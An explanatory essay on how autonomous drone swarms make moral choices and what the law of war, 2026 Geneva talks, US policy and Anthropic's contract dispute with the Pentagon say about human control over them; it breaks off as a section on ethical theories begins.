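# Ethical decisions by autonomous drone swarms: how they should be made and whether current AI can make them without a human

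## What is a drone swarm, and where does its software make moral choices?

A drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate through shared software, so that one person can direct the group without flying each aircraft. Armed forces use small swarms for reconnaissance, supply and attack. Fire services and universities test them against wildfires, and researchers hope to use them to search for missing people and triage the injured after a disaster. In each job, the software divides up the work and changes the plan as events unfold. It makes moral choices when it decides who gets help first, who is put at risk and, in war, who is attacked.

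Militaries demonstrated drone swarms for years before using them regularly. The United States launched more than 100 small drones from three fighter jets in 2016, and Israeli officials said in 2021 that their forces had used a swarm in Gaza. In September 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported the first known routine use in combat, in Ukraine. The Greek newspaper To Vima carried the report as *AI powered drone swarms have now entered the battlefield*.

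Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) counts "swarm" among the most overused words of the war in Ukraine, because commentators routinely apply it to large Russian attacks with Shahed drones. A hundred drones that each fly a preset route are not a swarm, because they don't coordinate. According to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, Serhii Kupriienko, who heads the Ukrainian software company Swarmer, reserves the word for groups in which every drone has full information about all the others and can decide independently, with no leader and no single point of failure. Longo's *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of swarms in disaster response, also includes decentralised coordination in its definition. Bob Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, told the Wall Street Journal that many would expect a full swarm to have hundreds of drones. The broader definition above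 suits a discussion of ethics better, since even a group of three can leave one person waiting in order to reach another.

### How the coordination software works

The coordination algorithm combines the drones' information, assigns tasks and plans movements. It repeats this cycle throughout the flight.

Three drones searching a flooded town each sense their surroundings with cameras and track their own position and battery. The software then merges these data into a shared picture, often a grid in which each square has an estimated chance that somebody is there, say 30 per cent. Suppose a drone flies over that square and its camera shows nobody. If the camera spots four out of five people who are present and never raises false alarms, the estimate falls to 0.3 × 0.2 ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7), or about 8 per cent. The estimate stays above zero because the camera may have missed someone.

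Next the software assigns tasks, and one common method is an auction. Three tasks are waiting: checking a warm spot on a rooftop that may be a person, searching a flooded school that nobody has searched yet, and photographing a bridge for ambulance crews before they cross it. Each drone's computer sends out a bid for each task, which in this case is the number of minutes the drone would have to fly to do it.

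| | Rooftop | School | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Drone B | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Drone C | 7 | 9 | 5 |

The lowest bid in the table wins, so drone A gets the rooftop, 2 minutes away, and leaves the auction. C then gets the bridge with the lowest remaining bid, 5 minutes. That leaves B with the school, 8 minutes away, for a total of 15 minutes of flying. Sending A to the school, B to the rooftop and C to the bridge would take 12 minutes of flying in total, and the last drone would reach its task after 5 minutes instead of 8. The auction misses this plan because it takes the lowest bid at each step and never revisits earlier assignments. However, it is quick, and the drones need to exchange only a few numbers.

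The software then plans a path for each drone that avoids collisions and stays within battery and radio range. The drones act, their sensors collect new data, and the cycle repeats. If C's battery fails or B finds the school empty, the next round of bids will differ.

Under central coordination, one computer on the ground or aboard a lead drone collects all the data and sends out the orders. With all nine numbers, it would find the 12-minute plan at once, but if that computer fails or its radio link drops, the group has no plan. Under decentralised coordination, every drone runs the same procedure and exchanges messages with whichever others are in range. Each keeps a list of the lowest bid it has received for every task, passes the list on, and gives up a task when a lower bid arrives. If one drone is lost, the others can still coordinate. However, drones can work from different information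 for a while. If a hill blocks the signal between A and B, both may fly to the rooftop, leaving no drone for the school. The messages can also strain the network. A Ukrainian officer told the Wall Street Journal that Swarmer's drones at one stage exchanged so much information that they overloaded theirs.

### In, on and out of the loop

Three standard terms describe a person's part in this cycle. A human *in* the loop must approve each action before the software carries it out. A human *on* the loop watches and can stop an action, but the software goes ahead if nobody objects, even if the operator has only looked away for a minute. With a human *out of* the loop, no person takes part after launch.

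The terms "in", "on" and "out of the loop" fit single functions better than whole machines. During one flight, a search swarm might avoid collisions without its supervisor's involvement (out of the loop), redraw its search areas while the supervisor watches (on the loop), and drop supplies near a crowd only with the supervisor's permission (in the loop).

Even at the most autonomous end of the scale, some human choices remain. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a single Swedish drone, not a swarm, that selected and bombed a target but relied on a map drawn by people. One human approval can also cover many later actions. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a Bloomberg article, describes a demonstration in the US state of Maryland by the drone software company Auterion. An operator selected the target, an old tank, and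 gave a single command, after which five drones with dummy charges completed the attack without a human in the loop.

Longo objects that control requires more than a person in the loop. People must also be able to understand what the system does, contest it and answer for it. Whether one operator can follow several drones closely enough to do that depends on workload as much as on design.

### Rules written by hand and behaviour learned from data

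An engineer can write a rule into the software, such as keeping 30 metres away from people or flying home when the battery falls to 25 per cent. Anyone who can read the code can check such a rule before take-off. But the rule covers only what the engineer foresaw, so a drone whose battery falls to 25 per cent will fly home even if it has just found a child clinging to a tree.

Other abilities can't be programmed this way, because nobody can write down what a person half buried in rubble looks like from the air. For these, developers use machine learning, in which a computer adjusts a large set of internal numbers until its outputs fit a collection of examples. *Strength in swarms*, the British Army's account of a swarm experiment, says AI needs thousands of images before it can reliably identify objects and tell friendly from enemy forces. One drone pilot who helped supply them called the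 work "a mammoth task". The trained system typically outputs a label with a score, such as "person, 0.7", and no line of code explains why the score is 0.7 rather than 0.4.

Software can learn to control a drone's movement as well as to recognise objects. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward when they turn out well. Bialas, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Teams to Autonomous Swarms*, trained a search swarm this way and compared it with ground teams and drone-assisted teams. The swarm located its target faster and covered more ground. But the comparison is uneven, because the human teams searched real terrain with real equipment, while the swarm flew only in simulation, where designers set the amount of wind, tree cover and radio trouble.

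When a swarm learns its behavior, the training examples and the reward determine some of the moral choices. A reward for a short *average* search time can teach the swarm to leave a remote farmhouse until last, because ten quick finds in the village outweigh one slow one. A reward for keeping the *longest* wait short would encourage it to search the farmhouse sooner. Either reward would affect the farmhouse's priority without a written rule that an inspector could find.

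### Open choices and hidden ones

Choices about whom to help, whom to put at risk, and whether to use force are plainly moral, as they would be if a human crew made them.

The choice of whom to help arises whenever people in need outnumber drones or rescuers. Triage, the sorting of casualties by urgency, can now be done partly from the air. Longo discusses the Aerial Remote Triage System, a protocol that ranks casualties by major bleeding, ability to walk, consciousness and signs of life. It has a "violet" category for cases in which nobody can ethically pronounce a person dead from a distance. Whoever wrote that protocol decided much of the order of rescue before any supervisor looked at a screen.

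Software has to weigh risks to different people when it chooses a drone's flight path. Suppose the straight route to a casualty takes 4 minutes and crosses a crowded street, while a detour along the river takes 6. A drone that fell on the street could injure someone, but the two extra minutes could harm the casualty. The software chooses using a cost function, a formula that scores possible plans, and picks the plan with the lowest score. The formula must include a figure for the danger to the crowd, because leaving it out has the same effect as setting it to zero. Using a group of drones complicates the calculation, since many small risks can add up.

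The most serious moral choices are whether to use force at all and against whom. International law restricts both. Software that picks the moment of an attack can also affect who is hurt, because a street that was empty when a commander gave the order may have someone walking along it a minute later.

Other moral choices are harder to spot because they look like ordinary settings. If drone C drops out of the auction before the bidding, A still wins the rooftop. B can reach the bridge in 6 minutes and the school in 8, so it flies to the bridge, leaving the school for later. It does so because the bids include only flight time, not because anyone judged that a photograph of a bridge matters more than a school.

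An engineer can change this by dividing each bid by a priority number, for instance 4 for the school and 1 for the other two tasks. A's bid for the school drops from 3 to 0.75, which beats its bid of 2 for the rooftop. A then goes to the school, B goes to the rooftop, and the bridge waits. Any priority above 1.5 for the school would have the same result. The priority number therefore determines which task waits, and making the bridge wait may be right, or it may hold up ambulances on which several lives depend.

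Choices about data can have the same effect. Rescuers may use signals from mobile phones to estimate where people are. If two districts have 1,000 residents each, but one has 800 working phones and the other has 200, a search plan that allots flying time in proportion to phones gives the first district four times as much per resident. The people who get less are likely to include small children, the very old, the poor, and anyone whose phone battery died in the flood. Longo warns that being visible to the system may come to mean being eligible for rescue.

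Thresholds are another example. Suppose a thermal camera picks up 100 warm spots, of which 10 are people. With a low threshold, the software might report 9 of the people along with 60 animals and car engines, sending drones on dozens of wasted trips while others wait. With a high threshold, it might report only 5 false alarms but leave 4 of the 10 people unreported. The square with the 8 per cent estimate also needs a threshold, since someone must set the figure at which the search moves on for good. As Longo points out, the screen matters too, because the ranking of messages and the prominence of symbols determine which casualty a supervisor sees first, and a display that blends conflicting readings into one colour hides the doubt that might have prompted a second look.

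So "the swarm decided" can conflate two choices. The software makes one when it follows a rule and sends drone A to the school because the school has a priority of 4. A person made the other by setting that priority at 4 instead of 1 or 10, possibly months earlier and without thinking of it as an ethical question. A swarm may apply priorities very well without being able to tell whether they are good.

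The line is not always this clear. When behaviour is learned, the priority comes from training, using examples and a reward that people selected, and no one writes it explicitly. A rule can also fail to fit the situation. If drone B arrives to photograph the bridge and there are people stranded on it, a program that only applies its task list takes the photograph and leaves. Longo would let a swarm search, map and detect hazards by itself, but would have people decide rescue priorities, acceptable risks to responders, uses that affect privacy, and exceptional cases. That division is sensible, but exceptional cases are difficult because the drone encounters them before any person knows of them. Its software must at least be able to recognise when to ask a person.

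### What swarms decided for themselves in 2025 and 2026

The swarms in use today mostly choose routes, keep the drones apart and divide tasks among them. In some attacks they also decide when to release a weapon. People choose the mission and the area and, according to the developers, approve the target.

Ukraine provides most of the evidence from combat. The officer who spoke to the Wall Street Journal in 2025 said one unit had used Swarmer's software more than a hundred times, typically with three drones. Other units had flown up to eight together, and the company had tested 25. A common mission paired one reconnaissance drone with two that carried small bombs, and took three people instead of the nine needed without the software. An operator gave the drones an area to search and the command to engage, and the drones then decided among themselves which would release bombs and when.

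Swarmer told the newspaper that a human ultimately decides whether to pull the trigger. An operator who gives the command after a target is sighted has approved that particular target, but one who gives it along with the search area, before anything is sighted, has approved only a kind of target, and the software determines what counts as one. The newspaper's description allows either reading. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, describe the stricter arrangement, in which software helps determine which drone is best placed to continue, and the operator confirms the target and makes the final decision. Fink and Westlake develop such systems and want NATO to adopt them, so their account is better evidence of how the system is meant to work than of what every unit does under fire. They also report that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024,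 but that total does not show how many involved drones working as a group.

A shortage of people is a strong reason to give each operator more drones. In August, Mukhina's *One pilot, five bombers* (2026) reported that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian unit, had put five bomber drones under a single operator. In November, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) described groups of drones delivering cargo to the front. The operator marks an area on a map, the software plans routes for the whole group and prevents collisions, and the operator takes manual control only in the final minutes. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month. The ministry did not say how many drones were in a group. Allied armies were still experimenting. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026) describes Australian, American and British soldiers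 programming swarms to pick out targets in English woodland.

Civil swarms are further behind. Bialas and colleagues note that rescue services have generally flown drones by hand, and call assisted and fully autonomous operation "largely unexplored". Lancashire Fire and Rescue Service described a 2024 trial in Cornwall in which one large drone and three smaller ones found and approached small, controlled fires. *Autonomous Cessna 150, Helicopter Team Up in Rescue Test* (Ryan, October 2026) reports a demonstration in which one human commander coordinated two autonomous aircraft.

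The hardest public test so far was an $11 million wildfire competition run by the XPRIZE foundation, which announced the awards in September (XPRIZE, 2026). One of its two tracks required an autonomous response to fires. Attwood's (2026) *Award for Bristol drones that target wildfires with autonomous response* reported that one team won $500,000. Its swarm grew out of more than six years of work and close collaboration with firefighters, according to the University of Bristol's *Bristol robotics experts reach global $5M XPRIZE Wildfire finals in Alaska*. The American defence company Anduril received $2.2 million. Yet Mouallem's *How to win an XPRIZE* recounts that Anduril's fleet of autonomous aircraft failed to detect either of its first two test fires at the Alaska finals, and that nobody won the grand prize.

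## What does the law require, and where do states and companies draw the line?

The law of war has no special rules for drone swarms, but its general rules on attacks apply to any weapon. The fullest statement of those rules is *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Pocar, using figures from 2001, listed India, Iran, Israel, Pakistan, Turkey and the United States among the states that had not ratified it, and the United States still hasn't. The treaty's central rules bind those states anyway as customary law, which arises from what states consistently do and accept as binding.

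Each rule combines questions of fact with judgements of value. Better information can settle questions of fact, and a swarm with better sensors could count the people inside a building more reliably. But even with all the information, two officers who agree that four civilians are inside may still disagree about whether the target justifies the danger to them.

### Distinction: whom and what a swarm may attack

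Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives. They may direct operations only against military objectives. Under article 51, civilians lose their protection only "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities".

The legal categories depend largely on facts, such as whether a vehicle is a tank or a tractor and whether the man beside it is carrying a rifle or a spade, but they also depend on meaning and purpose. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of war, gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. Drone footage of the theft would look the same whatever the thief's motive, but the ICRC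 says that a thief who wants to sell the weapons remains protected, while one who takes them to help the enemy is directly participating in hostilities and loses protection while doing so.

Article 52 sets a two-part test for attacking objects. A military objective must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. A warship or a military radar nearly always meets the first condition. A hotel meets it only while it houses troops, and a requisitioned van only while it carries soldiers to the front. Whether the van has soldiers in it is a question of fact, but deciding if its destruction would bring a definite advantage takes military judgement. The ICRC therefore wants autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature. Software looking for the enemy's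 repurposed trucks could easily select similar trucks full of fleeing families.

Article 50 of the treaty also requires an attacker to treat a person of doubtful status as a civilian, and article 52 creates a similar presumption for homes, schools and places of worship. Neither article gives a percentage at which doubt ends. If software labels people "soldier, 0.7" and its scores are accurate on average, about three in ten of those people are not soldiers. Whoever sets the threshold for action decides how much doubt the attacker may disregard, and would still have to decide this if the scores were better calibrated.

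Article 51 also bans indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon that the attacker can't direct at a specific military objective. The ICRC says that using a system whose output nobody can understand, predict or explain is like firing blind. It applies this argument to complex swarms that use machine learning. The drones' interactions can produce behaviour that isn't in any single drone's program, so a commander can forecast the result only as a range of probabilities. The ICRC concludes that such weapons would likely be indiscriminate by nature and therefore unlawful everywhere.

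That conclusion seems too broad. Gunners can predict where shells will land only as a range of probabilities, yet artillery is lawful in many settings. A commander needs to know how wide that range is, and to have tested it in conditions like those of the attack. A swarm that stays inside a fenced airfield in 10,000 realistic trials is more predictable than one that has flown twenty times in good weather, even if no one can explain every turn either makes. The objection is strongest against swarms whose software keeps learning after launch, because the software is then no longer the version that was tested.

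### Proportionality: why "excessive" is not a fixed ratio

Even an attack on a military objective can be illegal. Article 51 forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian death, injury or damage "which would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to apply the same test.

The factual part requires planners to estimate how many people are near the target, what the weapon will do, and what will happen afterwards. The ICRC counts indirect effects that are reasonably foreseeable, however distant in time or place. If an attack on a power line stops the pumps that supply a hospital with water, the harm to its patients counts. Planners must also forecast the military gain, leaving out speculative benefits.

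Comparing the two forecasts is a value judgement, and the treaty sets no ratio between them. Suppose an army adopted a limit of one civilian death for every five enemy soldiers killed. The limit could not be applied to an empty bridge, whose destruction kills no soldiers but may stop an armoured column from reaching a town. The limit also would not reflect timing. Destroying the bridge a week after the war has moved elsewhere may endanger as many civilians as destroying it in the hour before the column arrives, but the military advantage would have almost disappeared.

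A fixed cap on civilian deaths ignores the military value of the target. A cap of two would allow an attack that kills two civilians to destroy a single supply truck, but forbid one that kills three to destroy a missile battery about to fire on a city. It is also hard to compare attacks when the number of deaths is uncertain. Suppose one attack will almost certainly kill one civilian, while another has a one in ten chance of killing ten. The expected number of deaths is about one in both cases, but a reasonable commander might consider the second attack worse, and article 51 neither forbids nor requires that view.

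An engineer could write a formula that multiplies expected civilian harm by a weight and subtracts the result from expected military advantage. Software would apply the formula consistently, but the weight would reflect someone's judgment, made before the circumstances were known, of how much civilian lives count against military gains. An army can use the score to flag cases for a lawyer to review, but treating every unflagged attack as lawful would replace the legal test with a different one.

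Swarms raise a further problem because lawyers disagree about what counts as one attack. Several states, including Australia, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, assess the military advantage expected from the attack as a whole and not only from its parts. Suppose ten drones each strike one of ten radars that together protect an air base, and planners expect each strike to injure one civilian. Destroying one radar achieves little if the other nine still cover the same sky, but destroying all ten lets aircraft reach the base undetected by them. Each strike may therefore look excessive when judged alone, while the whole operation may not.

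The ICRC accepts this wider view when the strikes serve a single composite objective, such as an air-defence system, but not when a swarm hits ten unrelated trucks that cross its path. It treats each selection and engagement of a target as a separate attack, which begins when a person activates the system. A swarm's ability to change its plan makes this harder. If six of the ten drones fail on the way, the remaining four may no longer achieve the advantage that justified the civilian injuries. The software would need to detect this, and someone would have to decide again whether the attack is justified.

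### Precautions: checking, choosing and calling off

Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that civilian harm will be excessive.

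"Feasible" means practicable in all the circumstances, both humanitarian and military. Whether a second look is feasible depends partly on facts, such as whether the drone has enough battery and whether the radio link works, but also on a judgement about how much delay or danger an attacker should accept for the sake of civilians. If a second look takes four minutes and gives the enemy a 20 per cent chance of escaping, deciding whether to take it still requires that judgement.

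The ICRC argues that an army can't skip a precaution because it chose an autonomous weapon. If a swarm reacts too fast for its supervisor to intervene, and the army could have used a slower weapon that a person could call back, the duty to minimise harm may require the slower weapon. A timer that switches a drone off after 20 minutes helps, but the army still has a duty to check whether, for example, a bus has arrived after five minutes.

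The longer a swarm operates, the less its commander can know in advance about what it will encounter. If, for example, there is a 5 per cent chance in any hour that a civilian vehicle resembling the target will enter the swarm's area, and the hours are independent, the chance is about 0.9 per cent over ten minutes and about 26 per cent over six hours (1 − 0.95⁶). The six-hour mission would carry about thirty times the risk of such a vehicle entering the area, even if the approval, software and target description were identical.

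### People who surrender or are wounded

A combatant who is a lawful target may become protected within seconds. Article 41 forbids attacking anyone who is *hors de combat* ("out of the fight"). This covers people in the enemy's power, people who clearly express an intention to surrender, and people whom wounds or sickness have left unconscious or otherwise unable to defend themselves. They stay protected as long as they commit no hostile act and don't try to escape.

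Unconsciousness is a medical fact, though it may be hard to detect from the air, whereas a gesture has to be interpreted. States disagree even about the white flag, which Belgium and France regard as a sign of surrender and Canada and the United States regard as a request to talk. A soldier bending to put down a rifle may also move much like one about to raise it. The ICRC doubts that a weapon working from a general description of its target could reliably tell the two apart.

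The protection covers anyone the attacker recognises as out of the fight and anyone who "should be recognized" as such. Deciding who should have been recognised partly involves judging whether the attacker took reasonable care. An army therefore could not avoid the rule by buying drones with cameras too poor to see raised hands, because it should have foreseen that some soldiers would surrender.

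Several drones together can create a legal problem that a single bomb does not. If the first drone wounds everyone in a trench, the law protects those people from attack by the second. A coordination algorithm that only marks the trench as "occupied" would send the second drone anyway. The ICRC warns that using such weapons at scale, without the ability to recognise surrender or injury, may violate article 40's ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors. Whether it does depends on the circumstances and on how people use the weapons.

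### Lethal force outside war

Police and border guards work under stricter rules than armies at war. An army may attack enemy combatants because they are combatants, even while they sleep, but human rights law does not let police kill anyone for belonging to a group. The United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials* (1990) permits the intentional lethal use of firearms only when it is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". Officers must normally identify themselves and give a clear warning, and they may use firearms only when less extreme means are insufficient.

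In peacetime, deciding whether to use lethal force against a suspect near a hostage requires judging whether that particular suspect poses a grave and immediate enough danger and whether there is still time to talk, as well as establishing facts such as the distance between the two. The decision must also take the suspect's life into account, whereas wartime proportionality weighs military advantage only against harm to civilians. Releasing an armed swarm with a description of people to attack would therefore be very hard to justify in peacetime, however accurate the description.

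The stricter rule can still apply during an armed conflict. Soldiers who control a riot or run a checkpoint may be enforcing the law rather than fighting an enemy, and people in the crowd don't become targets just because a war is going on nearby. Before the swarm takes off, somebody has to determine which body of law applies, but the situation can change while it is in the air.

### Does existing law already require a human to decide?

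The parties to the main weapons treaty agreed in 2019 that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, and almost nobody in this debate disagrees. The dispute is over what the law requires. People often confuse the question of whether humans must judge if an attack is lawful with the question of whether a person must approve every strike.

The ICRC answers yes to the first question. Article 57 places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and a machine can't hold a legal duty or be held responsible for breaking one. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon must therefore consider every strike it might make, across the whole area and period of its operation. The ICRC says this is possible only within tight limits on targets, place, duration and number of strikes. It notes that most autonomous weapons in use today already work within such limits. They defend against missiles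 or attack objects such as radars, usually where there are no civilians and under the supervision of an operator who can intervene.

On this reading, a person does not have to trigger each shot. A naval crew that switches on a defence against incoming missiles has exercised human judgement, provided it knows what the system will do. The same reasoning would allow a swarm to attack several tanks in an empty desert for ten minutes, but it would be very difficult to extend to a swarm that spends a day looking for fighters in a town.

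Russia most clearly takes the opposing position. Its delegation argued that existing law already governs autonomous technology, according to the legal news site Jurist. There is a serious argument for this view. The rules apply whatever the technology, so a swarm that can't comply with them is already unlawful, and article 36 requires states to review new weapons before adopting them. A commander who releases an unsuitable weapon is already responsible. A detailed treaty could also lock in assumptions about machines that become outdated, or ban a system that would spare more civilians than the alternatives.

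The weakness of this argument is that states reach different results from the same general rules. One country's reviewer may approve a day-long mission that another's would forbid, and both can cite article 57. Reviews also become harder when software changes, because the ICRC considers a new review necessary whenever learning alters how a weapon selects or engages targets. The ICRC acknowledges that existing law leaves questions open and that states disagree about the limits it sets. It wants a new treaty to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and to restrict the rest.

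Its precedent is the landmine, a crude autonomous weapon that a person or vehicle sets off. States restricted mines in 1980 and tightened the restrictions in 1996, and most banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. States also banned blinding laser weapons before any army used them in battle. These precedents support acting early. But a mine cannot tell a soldier from a child, while a drone may be able to in some conditions, so the landmine comparison does not prove that every autonomous weapon aimed at people must remain unlawful however well it performs. The separate argument that a machine should never decide to kill a person rests on human dignity rather than error rates.

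The text of Additional Protocol I supports the reading that people must make the legal judgements and keep checking the facts as far as feasible, but it contains no general rule that a person must approve each strike. Whether advance approval is enough depends on how much can change before the weapon acts.

### What states agreed in Geneva in November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that lets them add protocols on particular weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a decision. In June, the ICRC (2026) asked the parties to launch negotiations on a new protocol at that year's review conference. The UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president repeated the call in August, warning in a joint statement that a race towards greater autonomy was "already well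 underway" (ABC News, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*).

The conference ended on Saturday 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist reported that the parties instead gave their group of government experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The parties will decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework only after the text is drafted.

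Delegates spent much of the week on procedure. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, blocked formal negotiations and kept out observers, including the European Union, according to *UN talks fail to agree rules for 'killer robots'* (Stanciuc, 2026), which drew on reporting by Politico and NPR. Delegates continued informally, and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Negotiators announced a deal at 4.30 in the morning.

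Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported wide support in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously, as states that support such an instrument or are open to negotiating one. France wanted a hybrid document with binding and voluntary parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument", a term that leaves its legal force open. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that some of the states that wanted binding rules softened their demands in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

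Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United Kingdom, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. This evidence is second-hand and comes from the opposing side in the negotiations, but it fits British policy. The UK's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), a policy paper on military AI, rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Like the American wording, "context-appropriate" lets the government decide how much involvement suits each case.

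China has supported a ban in principle, but only on a narrowly defined class of weapons. In a 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks, it described unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout their operation, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, the ban would not cover almost any swarm with a working stop command, and few commanders would want the weapons it did cover.

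Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC, in a statement quoted by Jurist, regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. The Swiss assessment has some merit, because the experts now have to produce an instrument rather than another discussion paper. But the decision does not restrict any weapon armies have today, and the consensus rule that stopped a binding mandate in 2026 will still apply in 2028. Until states agree on something stronger, the practical limits come from existing law and each country's own policy.

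### American policy: "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Certain autonomous weapons must also pass a review by senior officials before development and again before use.

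The directive requires "appropriate" human judgement, but not necessarily a human in the loop. American officials told the Geneva expert group in 2018 that "appropriate" was deliberately flexible because the right level of judgement varies with the weapon, the task and the setting. The decision to switch on an automatic defence may be enough for a ship under missile attack, while a strike beside a school could require someone to look at that target immediately before the attack. The directive leaves both possibilities open and gives no formula for the cases in between.

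This flexibility is practical, since requiring individual approval could make a missile defence useless, but it also makes violations hard to identify. An officer who approves a swarm's search area and target type and then watches a screen for six hours has exercised some judgement, but the directive alone doesn't establish whether it was appropriate. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. In July, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the definitions at a time when people could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant.

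Senators have tried to give the phrase more content. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill, whose provisions on autonomy largely follow a proposal by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The Republican majority accepted the text into the draft. It would keep the directive's wording and write the 2023 review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association, it would also require that:

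- human operators can supervise a system, intervene and end its operation;
- a fail-safe allows manual control;
- controllers receive adequate monitoring data;
- the system keeps records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

These requirements would let people supervise a swarm and intervene, but would not necessarily require them to approve each attack. They would still improve on simply calling for human judgement, because an inspector can test whether a stop command works. Records of targeting logic may be harder to provide for a swarm with learned behaviour, because a log would contain the swarm's scores but not the reasons for them.

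The draft would also require the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that systems work against adaptive adversaries, and would create a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. However, the administration's budget request would cut the testing office's funding by two-thirds. The draft would ban AI, without exception, from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee did not include a separate proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting.

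The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the new technologies, so its provisions do not amount to opposition to autonomous weapons. It approved them in June, but they become law only if both houses of Congress pass them in the same bill and the president signs it.

The Pentagon is reorganising itself to use far more drones. On 30 September, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which does not exist yet. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials plan to propose a first permanent commander to the president by 7 January 2027 and have an initial capability by 1 October 2027. A new unified command requires authority from Congress, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if legislation doesn't arrive. The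 command's stated mission is to build and sustain cheap uncrewed systems quickly and at scale. More of these weapons would mean more cases in which someone must decide what level of judgement is appropriate.

### Anthropic, the Pentagon and the limits that companies set

A company can set its own limits in the contract under which it supplies an AI model. From July 2025, Anthropic, which develops the large language model Claude, had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused to remove its restrictions on mass surveillance inside the United States and on fully autonomous weapons.

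In a statement on 26 February, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defined the latter as weapons that select and engage targets with no human in the loop. He wrote that they might prove critical to national defence, but that current frontier models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He also said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on improving reliability and that the department had not accepted.

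The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department had no interest in illegal mass surveillance or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He said it wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes and would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. The two sides' stated aims on weapons were closer than the quarrel suggested, and they disagreed mainly about who should set the limit.

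There is a good case for the government's view. Voters can remove elected leaders and courts can review what officials do, while a supplier's executives answer mainly to its owners. A commander also needs to know that software will remain available in an emergency. Yet a manufacturer may know better than its customer where a product fails, and refusing to sell it for a use in which it might kill the wrong people is a familiar precaution. "Lawful" is also a loose limit because there is dispute over what human judgement the law requires.

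On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts the use of its products in defence work. Anthropic sued in March, arguing that the government was punishing it for its views. The government said it was entitled to choose its suppliers and protect its operations. On 26 March, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures challenged in her court. On 8 April, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another statute while it considered the case. Neither early ruling decided whether an AI company's limits on autonomous weapons were wise or whether the law of war required them.

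Other companies accepted the Pentagon's general standard. Axios reported in February that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had agreed to all lawful uses in classified systems. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic and said it had kept a restriction on directing autonomous weapons. The contract language it published allowed all lawful purposes but barred the system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

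The last condition determines how much the restriction adds. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgement but does not generally require a person to approve each target, so a use that satisfies the directive might also satisfy the contract. OpenAI has pointed to other safeguards, including running its models in the cloud rather than on the weapons and keeping its own security-cleared staff involved. These safeguards may make some uses impractical, but they depend on the technical arrangement, whereas Anthropic's clause excluded fully autonomous weapons even if the government considered them lawful.

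## Which ethical theory should guide the swarm?

The law of war limits whom a swarm may attack, but it doesn't settle which of two groups a rescue swarm should help first. Ethical theories are meant to explain in general what makes such choices right or wrong. They give the same answers in many simple cases but differ on whether small benefits to many people can outweigh a large benefit to one, a choice a swarm could face in any flood.

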